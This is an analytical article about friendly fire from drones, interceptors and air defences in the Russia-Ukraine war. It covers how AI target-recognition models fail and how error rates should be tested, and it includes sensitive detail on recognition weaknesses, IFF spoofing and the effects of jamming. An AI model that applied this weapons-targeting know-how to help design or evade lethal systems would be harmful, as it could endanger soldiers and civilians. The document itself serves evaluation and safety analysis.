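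A drone could also hit friendly forces without anyone recognising it. If the drone has no transmitter, the unit that launched it cannot tell whether it hit a friendly truck, hit the enemy, crashed or ran into a net. Small Wars Journal points out that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it very hard to review a strike afterwards.

Soldiers hit by a friendly drone have little reason to suspect their own side. Fedorov told Kramer that Ukrainian drones cause about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. Even if he exaggerates, a Russian crew that survives a drone strike will reasonably assume that the drone was Ukrainian. Many small drones look alike and contain the same commercial parts, and the explosion destroys much of the evidence that could distinguish them. Even if the crew recognises the drone as Russian, it can't tell whether software or a pilot chose the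 truck.

Investigators also have better access to wreckage from attacks on the enemy than to wreckage from friendly fire. Ukraine could examine the Zaporizhzhia drones because they fell in Ukraine, and it had strong reasons to publish what it found. If a Russian drone hit Russian troops, Russian commanders would usually have the evidence and good reasons to keep it secret, including the morale of soldiers who work near the drones. Ukraine has a similar incentive to hide any such strike by its own drones, and an official who admitted that a self-targeting drone had killed Ukrainians would also be admitting that Ukraine used one.

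The Patriot shootdowns were much easier to establish than a comparable drone strike would be, because an air force notices when a jet doesn't return, and the Tornado's board of inquiry could reconstruct what the battery's computer had displayed. To confirm such a drone strike, investigators would need wreckage that they could trace to the victims' own army, software that was still readable and able to select targets, and evidence that no pilot had chosen the vehicle. Launch records would show whether people had sent the drone to the wrong place or the drone had strayed.

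An army could learn more about its own errors if each drone stored an encrypted record of what it labelled and attacked. Few of these records would survive if the drone exploded. Most of the recovered records would therefore come from duds, like the modules in Zaporizhzhia, and the army would learn least about the drones that had killed someone.

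## Drones and air defences that shoot down their own side's aircraft

In most of the friendly fire reported from this war, soldiers mistake their own side's drones for the enemy's and shoot them down, jam them or cut their cables. Both sides discuss these losses fairly openly, probably because losing a drone seldom kills anyone. There are also reports of crewed aircraft, nearly all of them Russian, being shot down by their own side, but those are harder to check.

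### Ukrainian soldiers against Ukrainian drones

In May 2026, Business Insider asked Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers about the problem, and the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarised their answers. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of drones and weapons, said friendly fire and friendly jamming were among the main reasons for equipment losses at the front. He thought the chaos of war justified such losses. He said that if something looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away, it may be better to shoot it down.

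An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h covers 100 metres in 3.6 seconds, which leaves little time to work out whose it is. A soldier who follows Rozhkov's rule has set the engagement threshold so low that identifying something as a drone is enough to fire on it, so strictly speaking the soldier hasn't misidentified anything.

The same reasoning applies to fibre-optic drones. Soldiers cut their control cables with scissors, knives or bare hands, and one said everyone in his unit carries scissors for the purpose. A strand of fibre lying across a field doesn't show who is flying the drone. Friendly fire is less of a problem for ground robots. DevDroid, which makes them, told Business Insider of a few minor accidents but doubted that Ukrainian soldiers fire on its robots out of confusion.

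Jammers work without identifying their targets, because they affect every drone that uses the jammed frequency. Dimko Zhluktenko, a drone operator in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told Baker of Business Insider that friendly jamming had recently hit his unit. Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones and Russia's Zala drones use the same frequencies, so a unit that jams one may well jam the other.

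Nobody has published a total of these losses. A pilot whose screen goes blank often can't tell whether the jammer was Russian or Ukrainian, so even a careful unit would struggle to count its own cases. Some losses also only look like friendly fire. The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* reports that Ukraine destroyed one of its own large Bayraktar drones over the capital in May 2023. The air force said it had lost control of the drone and shot it down on purpose.

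### How a Switchblade became a V2U

In January 2026, Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade published a video of a crew destroying what it said was a Russian V2U drone near Lyman. Serhii Beskrestnov recognised the drone as a Switchblade 600, an American attack drone that another Ukrainian group had launched. According to the Ukrainian news outlet Focus, he didn't blame the pilots. The two drones look very similar, interceptor pilots have very little time to identify a target, and commanders often demand results.

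He then learned that the Switchblade's crew had properly announced its flight, but a well-known monitoring system marked the drone as hostile while it was in the air. Ukrainian jammers cut its link, and it flew back to a fallback point near Ukrainian positions and circled there. The interceptor pilots saw a drone marked as hostile and behaving like an enemy, and shot it down.

The mark had caused the circling that seemed to confirm it, so the circling wasn't an independent check, and neither was the Tornado's missing IFF reply. It's unclear whether a person or software marked the drone wrongly, because Beskrestnov didn't say, and he didn't name the monitoring system. Forsal's *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował*, a Polish report, describes the operator firing without any verification. Beskrestnov's account is more detailed, and he spoke to the pilots,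 although they had a reason to defend themselves.

He said there were other such cases. Pilots sometimes shoot down Ukrainian long-range drones worth $300,000 each, and he recognises Ukrainian products in the wreckage that people send him to study. Some crews make the opposite error, holding fire on unfamiliar drones in case they are expensive ones belonging to Ukraine's security service or military intelligence.

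Beskrestnov expects the problem to grow as Ukraine adds interceptors and pilots. If the numbers of interceptor crews and friendly drones both double, there are roughly four times as many possible encounters between them. Novyny Donbasu, another Ukrainian outlet, reports that he expects such incidents to become more frequent without reliable friend-or-foe recognition.

### Russian drones as trophies

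Russian pro-war Telegram channels made similar complaints in April 2026. United24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* (2026), which cites The Moscow Times, reports that one channel blamed neighbouring units for not telling mobile fire groups, the teams that hunt drones, about friendly flights. The groups struggle to tell Russian drones from Ukrainian ones and shoot at anything in the air. Another channel, Boevoy Rezerv, claimed that some groups were presenting downed Russian drones as trophies to win awards. It published a photograph of a serviceman with a damaged Molniya, the type of Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Some officers reportedly stuck Ukrainian symbols on the wreckage.

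Digi24's Romanian report *Soldații ruși își doboară propriile drone și le prezintă comdandaților ca ucraiene* cites a third channel that linked the poor coordination to Russia's blocking of mobile internet and slowing of Telegram.

United24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the story, but Russian war bloggers have little reason to invent embarrassing accounts of their own army. One photograph doesn't show how common the practice is. If it is common, it distorts the statistics, because each false trophy is a friendly loss counted as an enemy one. The 63rd Brigade's video accidentally misreported a loss in the same way.

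Censor.NET's *Russian anti-aircraft drone accidentally shot down its own "Molniya"* describes a video in which a Russian interceptor hits a Russian Molniya carrying two FPV drones. The Ukrainian outlet guesses that the operator was too eager to report a kill, though a video can't show the operator's motive. An earlier Defense Mirror report, based on Russian sources, describes a tank unit that used an anti-drone rifle on its own artillery's drones as they returned from a mission. The same sources suspected friendly jammers when drones failed four or five kilometres behind the fighting, where they thought Ukrainian jamming was unlikely.

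### Russian jets and helicopters

Air defences that mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone endanger its crew. In October 2025, Ukraine's Navy said that Russian air defences had shot down a Russian Su-30SM fighter over Crimea while repelling Ukrainian drones. The Moscow Times' *Russia Shot Down Its Own Fighter Jet Over Crimea During Drone Attack* (2025) notes that the claim relies on radio messages the Navy said it had intercepted. Russian authorities had not commented, and pro-war channels said the cause was unknown. The crew ejected and survived.

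Later that month, the independent Russian outlet The Insider counted at least 17 Russian aircraft lost to friendly fire since February 2022. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Ka-52 shot down by its own forces, crew killed* (2025) breaks the total down into 12 planes and 5 helicopters. The Insider calls the cases documented, but that overstates the evidence for the latest one, a Ka-52 attack helicopter. Pro-war channels reported that loss, and one claimed that a Russian fighter had mistaken the helicopter for a drone.

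A similar report followed on 1 October 2026, when a Mi-8 helicopter crashed in Russia's Voronezh region, killing its crew of three. Ukrainian Telegram channels said that a Russian Su-35 fighter had shot it down after mistaking it for a Ukrainian drone, according to Taradiuk (2026), in *Russian Mi-8 helicopter reportedly shot down in friendly-fire incident over Voronezh Oblast*. Russia hasn't confirmed this, and nobody has verified it independently. A well-known Russian aviation blogger reported the loss without directly identifying a cause.

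If these accounts are right, the high base rate of enemy drones may explain part of the mistake. On the night of the Su-30SM loss, Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have destroyed 38 drones over Crimea and the Black Sea. If that jet had been the only Russian aircraft in the air, someone who called every aircraft a Ukrainian drone would have been right 38 times out of 39.

### An interceptor that identifies its own target

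In June 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Next-generation interceptors* an interceptor drone system that automates 95% of the process of intercepting a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers. The operator watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies the enemy drone, follows it and attacks it on its own. The ministry reports successful combat tests in the Kharkiv region.

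The 95% figure describes how much of the process is automatic, not how often the system is right. The ministry gave no figures for interceptions, misses or hits on friendly drones.

A false positive could occur before launch. If the operator's display shows a friendly drone as hostile, as happened with the Switchblade, the operator may select it as a target in good faith.

The interceptor could also reach the wrong aircraft. When Ukraine launched its interceptor programme in 2024, it asked for drones that could catch targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. At that speed, a target moves more than 400 metres in ten seconds. If the interceptor's information is ten seconds old, its camera has to search for the target and may find a friendly drone first. Similarly, the Patriot missile found an F/A-18 while flying towards a non-existent target.

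The onboard recognition could prevent some of these errors if the interceptor breaks off when the object doesn't look like a Shahed. Shaheds are Russian weapons in this war, so recognising the type is a much better guide to the side than it is with a T-72. A classifier that only separates "drone" from "bird" and "cloud" would not prevent these errors. The ministry's description doesn't make clear which kind of classifier the interceptor uses, or whether the operator can call off the attack after the interceptor has identified an object.

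The type of classifier matters more near the front, where many Ukrainian drones are flying, than deep inside Ukraine during a raid, when most of the drones in the air are Russian.

Distance also changes the pilot's decision to shoot. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in April 2026 that pilots were shooting down targets with interceptors from hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, according to Pakhnyuk (2026), in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says*. Rozhkov's 100-metre rule doesn't apply to a pilot in Lviv, who can let a doubtful drone pass without risking their own life. But that pilot also can't ask soldiers in the next trench whose drone it is, and has to rely on what the screen shows. Fedorov described the goal as detecting every enemy target in the air and stopping at least 95% of them. He named no goal for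 friendly drones lost, and a goal based only on enemy targets encourages crews to shoot when in doubt.

### Gun turrets that aim themselves

On 4 October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had installed twelve automatic machine-gun turrets where Russian jet-powered drones had been most active, including around Kyiv. The next day, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said the turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ihnat also said AI had "eliminated human error".

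That may be a fair description of the aiming. A drone flying at 500 km/h covers two kilometres in about 14 seconds, and an automated system can keep a heavy machine gun on it better than most people can. But if the system targets the wrong aircraft, accurate aim makes the error more lethal. Ihnat gave no figures for mistaken engagements, and it is unclear from the announcements whether a person approves each burst of fire.

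The friendly aircraft most at risk is probably a Ukrainian interceptor chasing the same Russian drone as the turret. The two would appear close together in the turret's camera, and the lock could move from one to the other, as the Lancet's did from a vehicle to debris. Designers could reduce this risk by setting a minimum target speed. Most interceptors are too slow to catch the jet-powered drones, so a turret that fires only at objects faster than those interceptors would not fire at them or at helicopters. It would also not fire at the slower Shaheds, and it could still hit a low-flying friendly jet.

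### IFF on a small drone

Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded query, would solve much of this problem, but Forsal reports that most drones at the front lack it. Units put drones into service quickly, modify them locally and fly them outside any central system. The physical and economic obstacles below are inferred from how IFF works, not from published tests on front-line drones.

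A transponder takes up weight. If it weighs 200 grams with its antenna, it uses a tenth of the load of a drone that can carry two kilograms. It also costs money, and whether it is worth the price depends mostly on the drone:

most an army should pay per transponder = value of the drone × reduction in the chance of losing it to friendly fire

If a transponder cuts that chance by five percentage points, it is worth up to $75 on a $1,500 interceptor and up to $15,000 on one of the $300,000 drones that Beskrestnov mentioned, so it makes sense to equip the expensive drones first. Even then, everyone who might bring down a drone needs a device to query the transponder, which a soldier with scissors doesn't have.

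Jamming can block the IFF query or the reply. The Switchblade would probably have had this problem, because Ukrainian jammers were already targeting it when the interceptor arrived. A crew that treats the lack of a reply as proof that a drone is hostile would then shoot down drones its own side has jammed. Even aircraft with far better equipment can fail to reply, as Patriot's IFF failures showed.

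Small drones also often crash in enemy territory. If a transponder survives, the enemy may be able to use it to make an attack drone look friendly until the codes change. Frequent code changes shorten that period, but any friendly crew that misses an update looks like an enemy.

A drone that transmits can give away its position. An unencrypted transponder may answer an enemy's query, and even an encrypted reply is a radio signal that the enemy can trace. Russian forces may be interested in such signals. UNN's *A Russian "Shahed" drone was found to contain a component* describes photographs that appear to show an antenna from a Soviet-era IFF system in a Shahed's wreckage, perhaps installed to locate Ukrainian air-defence radars. No official source has confirmed the find or the antenna's purpose. A long-range drone could avoid some of the danger by switching off its transponder after crossing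 the front, when most friendly gunners are behind it.

### Flight plans and Delta

A cheaper solution is to tell people that the drone is coming. UNIAN reports that Ukrainian operators sometimes message neighbouring units to agree on a time and direction for safe passage. This needs no equipment on the drone, but it doesn't always work. The Switchblade's crew had followed the procedure, and it didn't help. Every unit along the route has to read the message and pass it on to whoever is holding the gun. The drone may also depart from the plan, for example if jamming makes it turn back early, circle or arrive from the wrong direction, and neighbouring units may then take it for an enemy.

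Ukraine's Delta system is meant to keep such information current. Topky's *Šokujúce priznanie ukrajinských vojakov* describes it as an online tool that combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors. According to UNIAN, Delta includes a layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones, which could reduce friendly fire. No published measurement shows whether it has.

The idea is sound because friendly forces can report where they are and enemies won't. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software that warned commanders of threats to small army units and robots. It treated friendly positions from GPS as precise and trustworthy, and enemy positions from sensors as highly uncertain. But those army units reported over a high-bandwidth network, whereas a drone over the front in Ukraine may stop reporting its position just when jamming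 has sent it off course.

Gaps in the reporting matter a great deal if crews shoot at every drone that doesn't appear on the friendly layer. Suppose 100 Ukrainian and 10 Russian drones are in the area. If 95 of the Ukrainian drones appear in Delta, crews would shoot at 15 drones, a third of them Ukrainian. If only 80 appear, they would shoot at 30, two thirds of them Ukrainian.

A shared map also spreads mistakes. A soldier who misidentifies a drone may be the only one to fire at it, but a wrong mark on the map reaches jamming and interceptor crews at the same time, and each may take the other's reaction as confirmation. Delta would help more if it kept "unknown" separate from "hostile" and showed the age of each report, so that a crew could see that a drone had been marked friendly until its signal disappeared two minutes earlier.

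Too many warnings can also be a problem. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false, and they expected a monitor with that rate to be useless in fast-moving operations. If Delta warned a crew about every friendly drone within several kilometres, the crew would probably stop looking at the warnings.

### Why troops can accept losing a drone

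Suppose soldiers in a trench shoot down 100 unidentified drones that come close, and only 10 are Russian. If each Russian drone would otherwise have had a 20% chance of killing or wounding somebody, the soldiers have prevented two casualties on average and destroyed 90 of their own side's drones, worth $90,000 at $1,000 each. Plenty of commanders would accept that loss, even though 90% of the drones shot down were friendly.

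A factory can replace a drone in days, but no army would accept the same numbers for a weapon aimed at people, because that would mean killing 90 of its own soldiers to stop 10 enemies. An error rate from air defence against drones therefore doesn't show what would be tolerable for a drone that searches for infantry, even if both use the same recognition software.

The trench example understates how useful a drone can be. A reconnaissance drone may be watching for an assault on the soldiers who shoot it down, and a supply drone may be on its way to a unit the enemy has cut off. Units that keep losing drones to their neighbours' fire may also stop flying them where they are most useful.

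The tolerance for false positives also depends on the object actually being a drone. The reported losses of the Ka-52 and the Mi-8 involved crewed helicopters over areas where Russian forces were hunting for drones. An automatic turret or interceptor could make the same mistake if its developers choose a permissive threshold because they assume a false positive destroys only a machine. They would need to measure separately how often the software labels a crewed aircraft as a drone, and use that rate to set the threshold wherever crewed aircraft fly.

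## Tests of machine and human target identification

Published tests seldom measure how often a recognition model labels friends as enemies, which requires showing it friends and counting the mistakes. Most measure whether software can find a vehicle or name its type, which is easier to check because the answer doesn't depend on which side is using the vehicle.

### What the claims from Ukraine leave out

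Lancelot Systems' claim that its model identifies Russian targets with "over 80% certainty" is ambiguous. The company's founder may have meant the confidence scores the model gave in his demonstration, that the model finds more than 80% of Russian vehicles, or that more than 80% of the objects it labels as Russian really are Russian. Only the last figure would reflect friendly vehicles mislabeled as Russian, and only if the test included friendly vehicles. A test that used only pictures of Russian tanks and empty fields could not measure that error.

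Suppose the company meant that the model finds 80 of every 100 Russian vehicles. A full result would still need a second row:

| | Labelled Russian | Labelled Ukrainian | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Russian vehicles | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 Ukrainian vehicles | ? | ? | ? |

The number of Ukrainian vehicles labelled Russian could be 2 or 60, and the company's claim would be equally true.

The officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who complained that AI-assisted drones miss tanks meant that the software fails to detect Russian vehicles. That doesn't show how often it labels friends as enemies either. A model may miss many tanks because its developers set a high engagement threshold, in which case it probably labels few friends as enemies. Or it may recognise vehicles badly, in which case it may be just as bad at telling the sides apart.

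Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because they are camouflaged. CSIS, however, citing interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that recognition software counters camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye, and that its range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Both accounts may be right about different targets, since Matviyuk also thinks autonomous targeting works well against forces that are not camouflaged. But a longer range doesn't make the software safer for friendly troops, since markings are even harder to see from a kilometre away.

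### Vehicles in snow, rain and poor video

The Dutch research organisation TNO has published two studies of military vehicle recognition. Both used versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures and their captions. Given a photograph and a list of labels, CLIP picks the label that fits best, even if it wasn't trained on those labels.

van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, collected about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72, the Leopard 2 and the 2S1 Gvozdika. They covered more and more of each test photograph with grey shapes that imitated snow, rain, vegetation or the edge of a building.

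One mid-sized model identified 81% of the clear photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when wide vertical bars covered about 80% of the picture, and by 60.2 points, to roughly 21%, when rain streaks covered the same area. The bars left whole pieces of the vehicle visible, but the rain broke up every part of it.

The researchers also trained a weaker model on their own vehicle photographs, adjusting only its final layer. Its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but its robustness score for snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. That score is the model's average accuracy across all levels of snow, divided by its accuracy on clear pictures. These figures imply that its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30.0% to 31.7%. An army that tested the model only on clear pictures would see a 32-point gain and miss that the training had barely helped in snow.

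These averages include pictures that the artificial snow covered completely, so they are lower than averages for ordinary winter weather would be. Grey dots on a photograph only obscure the view, while real snow also changes how the ground and the vehicle look.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested the same mid-sized model on real footage. They cut 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and labelled them by function, such as "military truck" or "self-propelled artillery". The model was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, which had low-quality footage.

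The team tested whether other AI software could find such weak spots automatically by grouping similar pictures and describing what they had in common. This worked fairly well on dog photographs to which the researchers had added artificial snow, blur and other obstructions. On the Ukrainian footage, the software put most of the low-quality pictures into one group, where the vehicle model was right 44% of the time. The software's description of the group mentioned silhouettes, colour and lighting but not the poor quality of the footage, so for now people have to look for the conditions in which a model fails.

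Neither study gives a friendly-fire rate. Every picture contained a vehicle, so the model was never tested on an empty field, where it might have reported a false target. The correct answers were vehicle types or functions, so a model that labelled a Ukrainian T-72 "T-72" would score a point without identifying whose tank it was. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) study thermal and night-time views because KIIT-MiTA, an existing set of military drone images, doesn't cover the variety of real conditions.

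### Objects outside the list

Tests like these also give the model a list that always contains the right answer. On a battlefield, the camera may show something that isn't on the list, such as an ally's new armoured vehicle.

Many classifiers have no way of saying "none of these". They give each label a raw score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

confidence in a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

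Suppose a tank gets raw scores of 5 for "T-72", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "artillery". The confidence in "T-72" is 93.6%. If an unfamiliar vehicle resembles all three much less and gets scores of 1, −2 and −3, the confidence in "T-72" is still 93.6%, because the gaps between the scores are the same. The percentage measures how much better one label fits than the others, so it can be high even when all three fit badly.

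Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, explain that models tested on ordinary images often give unjustifiably high confidence to unknown objects that resemble known ones. Their remedy is to make small changes to the model's internal settings and treat a change in its answer as a warning sign. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) likewise concludes that high confidence is not enough evidence to accept a known label.

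Neither paper tested weapons, but a friendly vehicle can easily be an unknown object that resembles a known one. If developers trained a model mostly on Russian equipment, a Ukrainian vehicle with an unusual cage or a new turret might fit the label "Russian armoured vehicle" better than any other label. Adding an "unknown" label helps only if the model learns to apply it to non-targets that closely resemble targets, which it would not learn from pictures of cows and houses.

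Small differences in appearance can also cause a civilian vehicle to be classified as military. *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) describes an experimental network that tended to label civilian trucks as military if they had dark cabins or were towing long green loads. It also labelled a fire truck as military, possibly because some training pictures of tanks and artillery showed bright red muzzle flames, leading it to associate red with weapons. The dataset was too small for firm conclusions, but a model trained to tell Russian trucks from Ukrainian ones could similarly pick up accidental clues.

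### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

The best-known example of an overconfident target-recognition system comes from a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program's accuracy in the second case was "maybe about 25 percent", although it put its own accuracy at 90%.

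Simpson blamed the training data. His figures come from a general's spoken summary, and Defense One doesn't give the number of images or explain how the Air Force calculated confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change made performance worse. The test also covered only finding missiles, and included no friendly ones that could be mistaken for enemy missiles.

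Even so, a gap of 65 percentage points is too large to dismiss as rounding in a speech. It also undermines the most obvious safety measure, a higher engagement threshold. If most of the wrong answers had scores near 90%, raising the threshold from 60% to 80% would have stopped few of them.

Engineers call a recognition model calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy. A model can be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated in some conditions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 labels in a test a score of 90%. Of these, 900 come from familiar viewing angles, and 855 of them (95%) are correct. The other 100 come from an unfamiliar angle, and only 45 are correct. Overall, 90% of the labels are correct, so the model appears calibrated. But if a drone approached from the unfamiliar angle, more than half of the labels it scored at 90% would be wrong.

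The TNO studies published since then focus on accuracy, so they show more about how weather and poor video affect recognition than about whether a commander could trust the score on the screen.

### Project Maven and human analysts

Project Maven, which the US military started in 2017, uses AI to find objects in drone footage, satellite images and other data. Air Force Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The newspaper attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

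On those figures, Maven's error rate was two and a half times the analysts' (40% against 16%). Air Force Times gives no result for analysts in bad weather, so Maven's disadvantage there could be larger or smaller. The article also omits what the objects were, how many the test included, and whether missing an object counted the same as labelling it wrongly. A system with 60% accuracy is much less dangerous to friendly troops if most of its errors are missed objects than if most are false targets.

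An older result, closer to a false-positive rate, comes from Project Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, where more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Kraus (2026) reports this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven. Maven has since improved and spread through the US armed forces, but Air Force Times was still relying on the 2024 comparison in 2026. The Pentagon may well have newer results that it hasn't released.

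A key member of the Maven team, who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot". He argued that software could have recognised patterns that the people involved missed, and that a machine "can't be worse than a human". The 2024 figures contradict that last claim, at least for recognising objects. His claim about the 2011 shot judges a single incident in hindsight, and Kraus mentions no test that gave an algorithm the same information.

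His argument still has some merit. During one US raid, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, so software with a worse overall record than people can catch some of their mistakes. To reduce friendly fire, however, it would have to recognise friends whom people had mistaken for enemies, which is a different task from detecting a hidden person.

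### People who approve a machine's choice

Psychologists, including Dzindolet and colleagues and, later, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), have long studied how people use imperfect aids to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public.

Participants classified aircraft as friendly or enemy in ten scenarios. After giving their own answer, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, which was sometimes wrong, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as having either high or low confidence. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not change their answer.

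This design distinguishes two opposite mistakes, automation bias and algorithm aversion, which a test that counted only final answers would mix together. People show automation bias when they abandon a correct answer after bad advice from a machine. They show algorithm aversion when they stick to a wrong answer despite good advice from a machine that they would have accepted from a person.

The rate at which people give up correct answers determines how much protection an approver offers. Suppose the machine has labelled a friendly vehicle as an enemy:

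share of wrong labels approved = e + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the chance that the operator would have made the same mistake alone, and s is the chance that an operator who would have been right alone accepts the machine's wrong label. If e is 10% and s is zero, the operator approves 10% of the wrong labels. With the same e, the operator approves 37% of them if s is 30%, and about half if s is 44%.

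The operator often has trouble with the same vehicles as the machine, so e may be well above 10%. If e is 40% and s is 30%, then 58% of the wrong labels get through.

Drone pilots may do worse than participants in the aircraft experiment. The participants had enough visual information to identify the aircraft, except in harder scenarios that hid one of three distinguishing features. A drone pilot may see only a few pixels of the target. The participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the recommendation. If a drone's screen immediately shows a box and the label "enemy", the pilot has no chance to form an independent opinion first. An interface could hide the label until the pilot has made a choice, but this would take extra time in an attack that may last only seconds.

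Time pressure can reduce approval to a formality. One officer told Manson he agreed with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." On its busiest day, according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass Ukraine 267 possible targets, about one every five and a half minutes around the clock. Rapid approval doesn't prove automation bias, since the suggestions may have been good. To test for that bias, an evaluator would have to slip in some wrong suggestions.

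The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such practice, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) quotes Army researchers who found "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" among them. Even an attentive approver may overlook an error that looks reasonable. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that AI-generated attack plans in a US Air Force test contained subtle mistakes, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Planning differs from recognising targets, but labelling a friendly T-72 "enemy T-72" is a similar error, because the operator can see that most of the label is right.

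Requiring human approval also doesn't reduce the number of enemies the machine misses, however careful the operator is, because the operator reviews only the targets the machine detects.

### What a friend-or-foe test would have to contain

An adequate test needs pairs of vehicles of the same make and model, one friendly and one enemy, at the same distances and with the same amount of mud and netting. Otherwise an AI model could score well by learning to associate dirt with enemy vehicles. Some of the friendly vehicles should be captured enemy equipment, and some should be types that were not in the AI model's training data. The test also needs soldiers from both sides, with armbands that are sometimes hidden, as well as civilian vehicles, wrecks, decoys and long stretches with no target.

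Developers should not know the test locations in advance. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe may perform poorly in the tropics or East Asia. Repeated tuning can make this worse, because each round fits the model more closely to the place where engineers test it. Evaluators therefore need locations, seasons and cameras that developers did not use.

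Testers also have to lock the software version and engagement threshold before the test. Otherwise, a company can see the results, raise the threshold until the friendly-fire errors disappear, and then lower it when customers complain that the drone misses tanks.

The results should give separate rates for friends labelled as enemies, clutter labelled as enemies and enemies missed, and should compare confidence with accuracy in each condition. If a person is supposed to approve attacks, testing the software alone can't show what a tired operator will approve. The test should therefore include real operators working under realistic time pressure and jamming, and some of the machine's suggestions should be wrong.

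Recorded flights would make much of this testing affordable. Evaluators can fly a camera past friendly vehicles hundreds of times, run the recognition software on the video and count how many times it would have attacked. They still need some flights in which the software steers an unarmed drone, because its steering changes what the camera records next.

### How many trials show that an error is rare

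Suppose the software has a chance p of labelling a friendly vehicle as an enemy on each encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no such errors in n encounters is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 trials without a mistake only about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Zero errors in 300 trials therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. When a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level.

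| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only encounters with friendly forces help measure how often the software mistakes a friend for a target. If a test includes 300 vehicles, 30 of them friendly, and the software makes no mistakes, the test establishes with 95% confidence only that this error rate is below about 10%. The Ukrainian ministry's guidance test of September 2026 gave each company up to three attempts at one designated target. If each drone had also flown past a friendly vehicle three times without attacking it, the error rate could still have been as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

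A good system can also fail a test that is too short. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the maximum the army allows, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. To give such a system a fair chance, evaluators need a longer test that allows a few errors, and they must decide how many to allow before the test begins.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Thirty pictures of one truck from one video are nearly the same picture, so a model that gets the first one right will probably get the rest right too. A rough correction is:

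effective number of trials = total pictures ÷ (1 + (pictures per vehicle − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if results for pictures of the same vehicle are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. If a test uses 30 pictures of each of 10 friendly vehicles and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 pictures are equivalent to about 19 independent trials. A test with no errors would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 14%.

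The TNO footage from Ukraine has the same weakness. Its 289 pictures come from only three videos, so they give just three examples of how the camera, place and weather can affect the result. The model made no mistakes in one group of 26 pictures, but its error rate on similar pictures could have been as high as 11%, even if all 26 had been independent.

Evaluators also need enough trials in each condition to make a claim about it. To rule out a 1% error rate separately in snow, rain, darkness and clear daylight, they need about 1,200 encounters with friendly vehicles, all without an error. If they pool the conditions instead, hundreds of successes in clear daylight can hide a few failures in snow.

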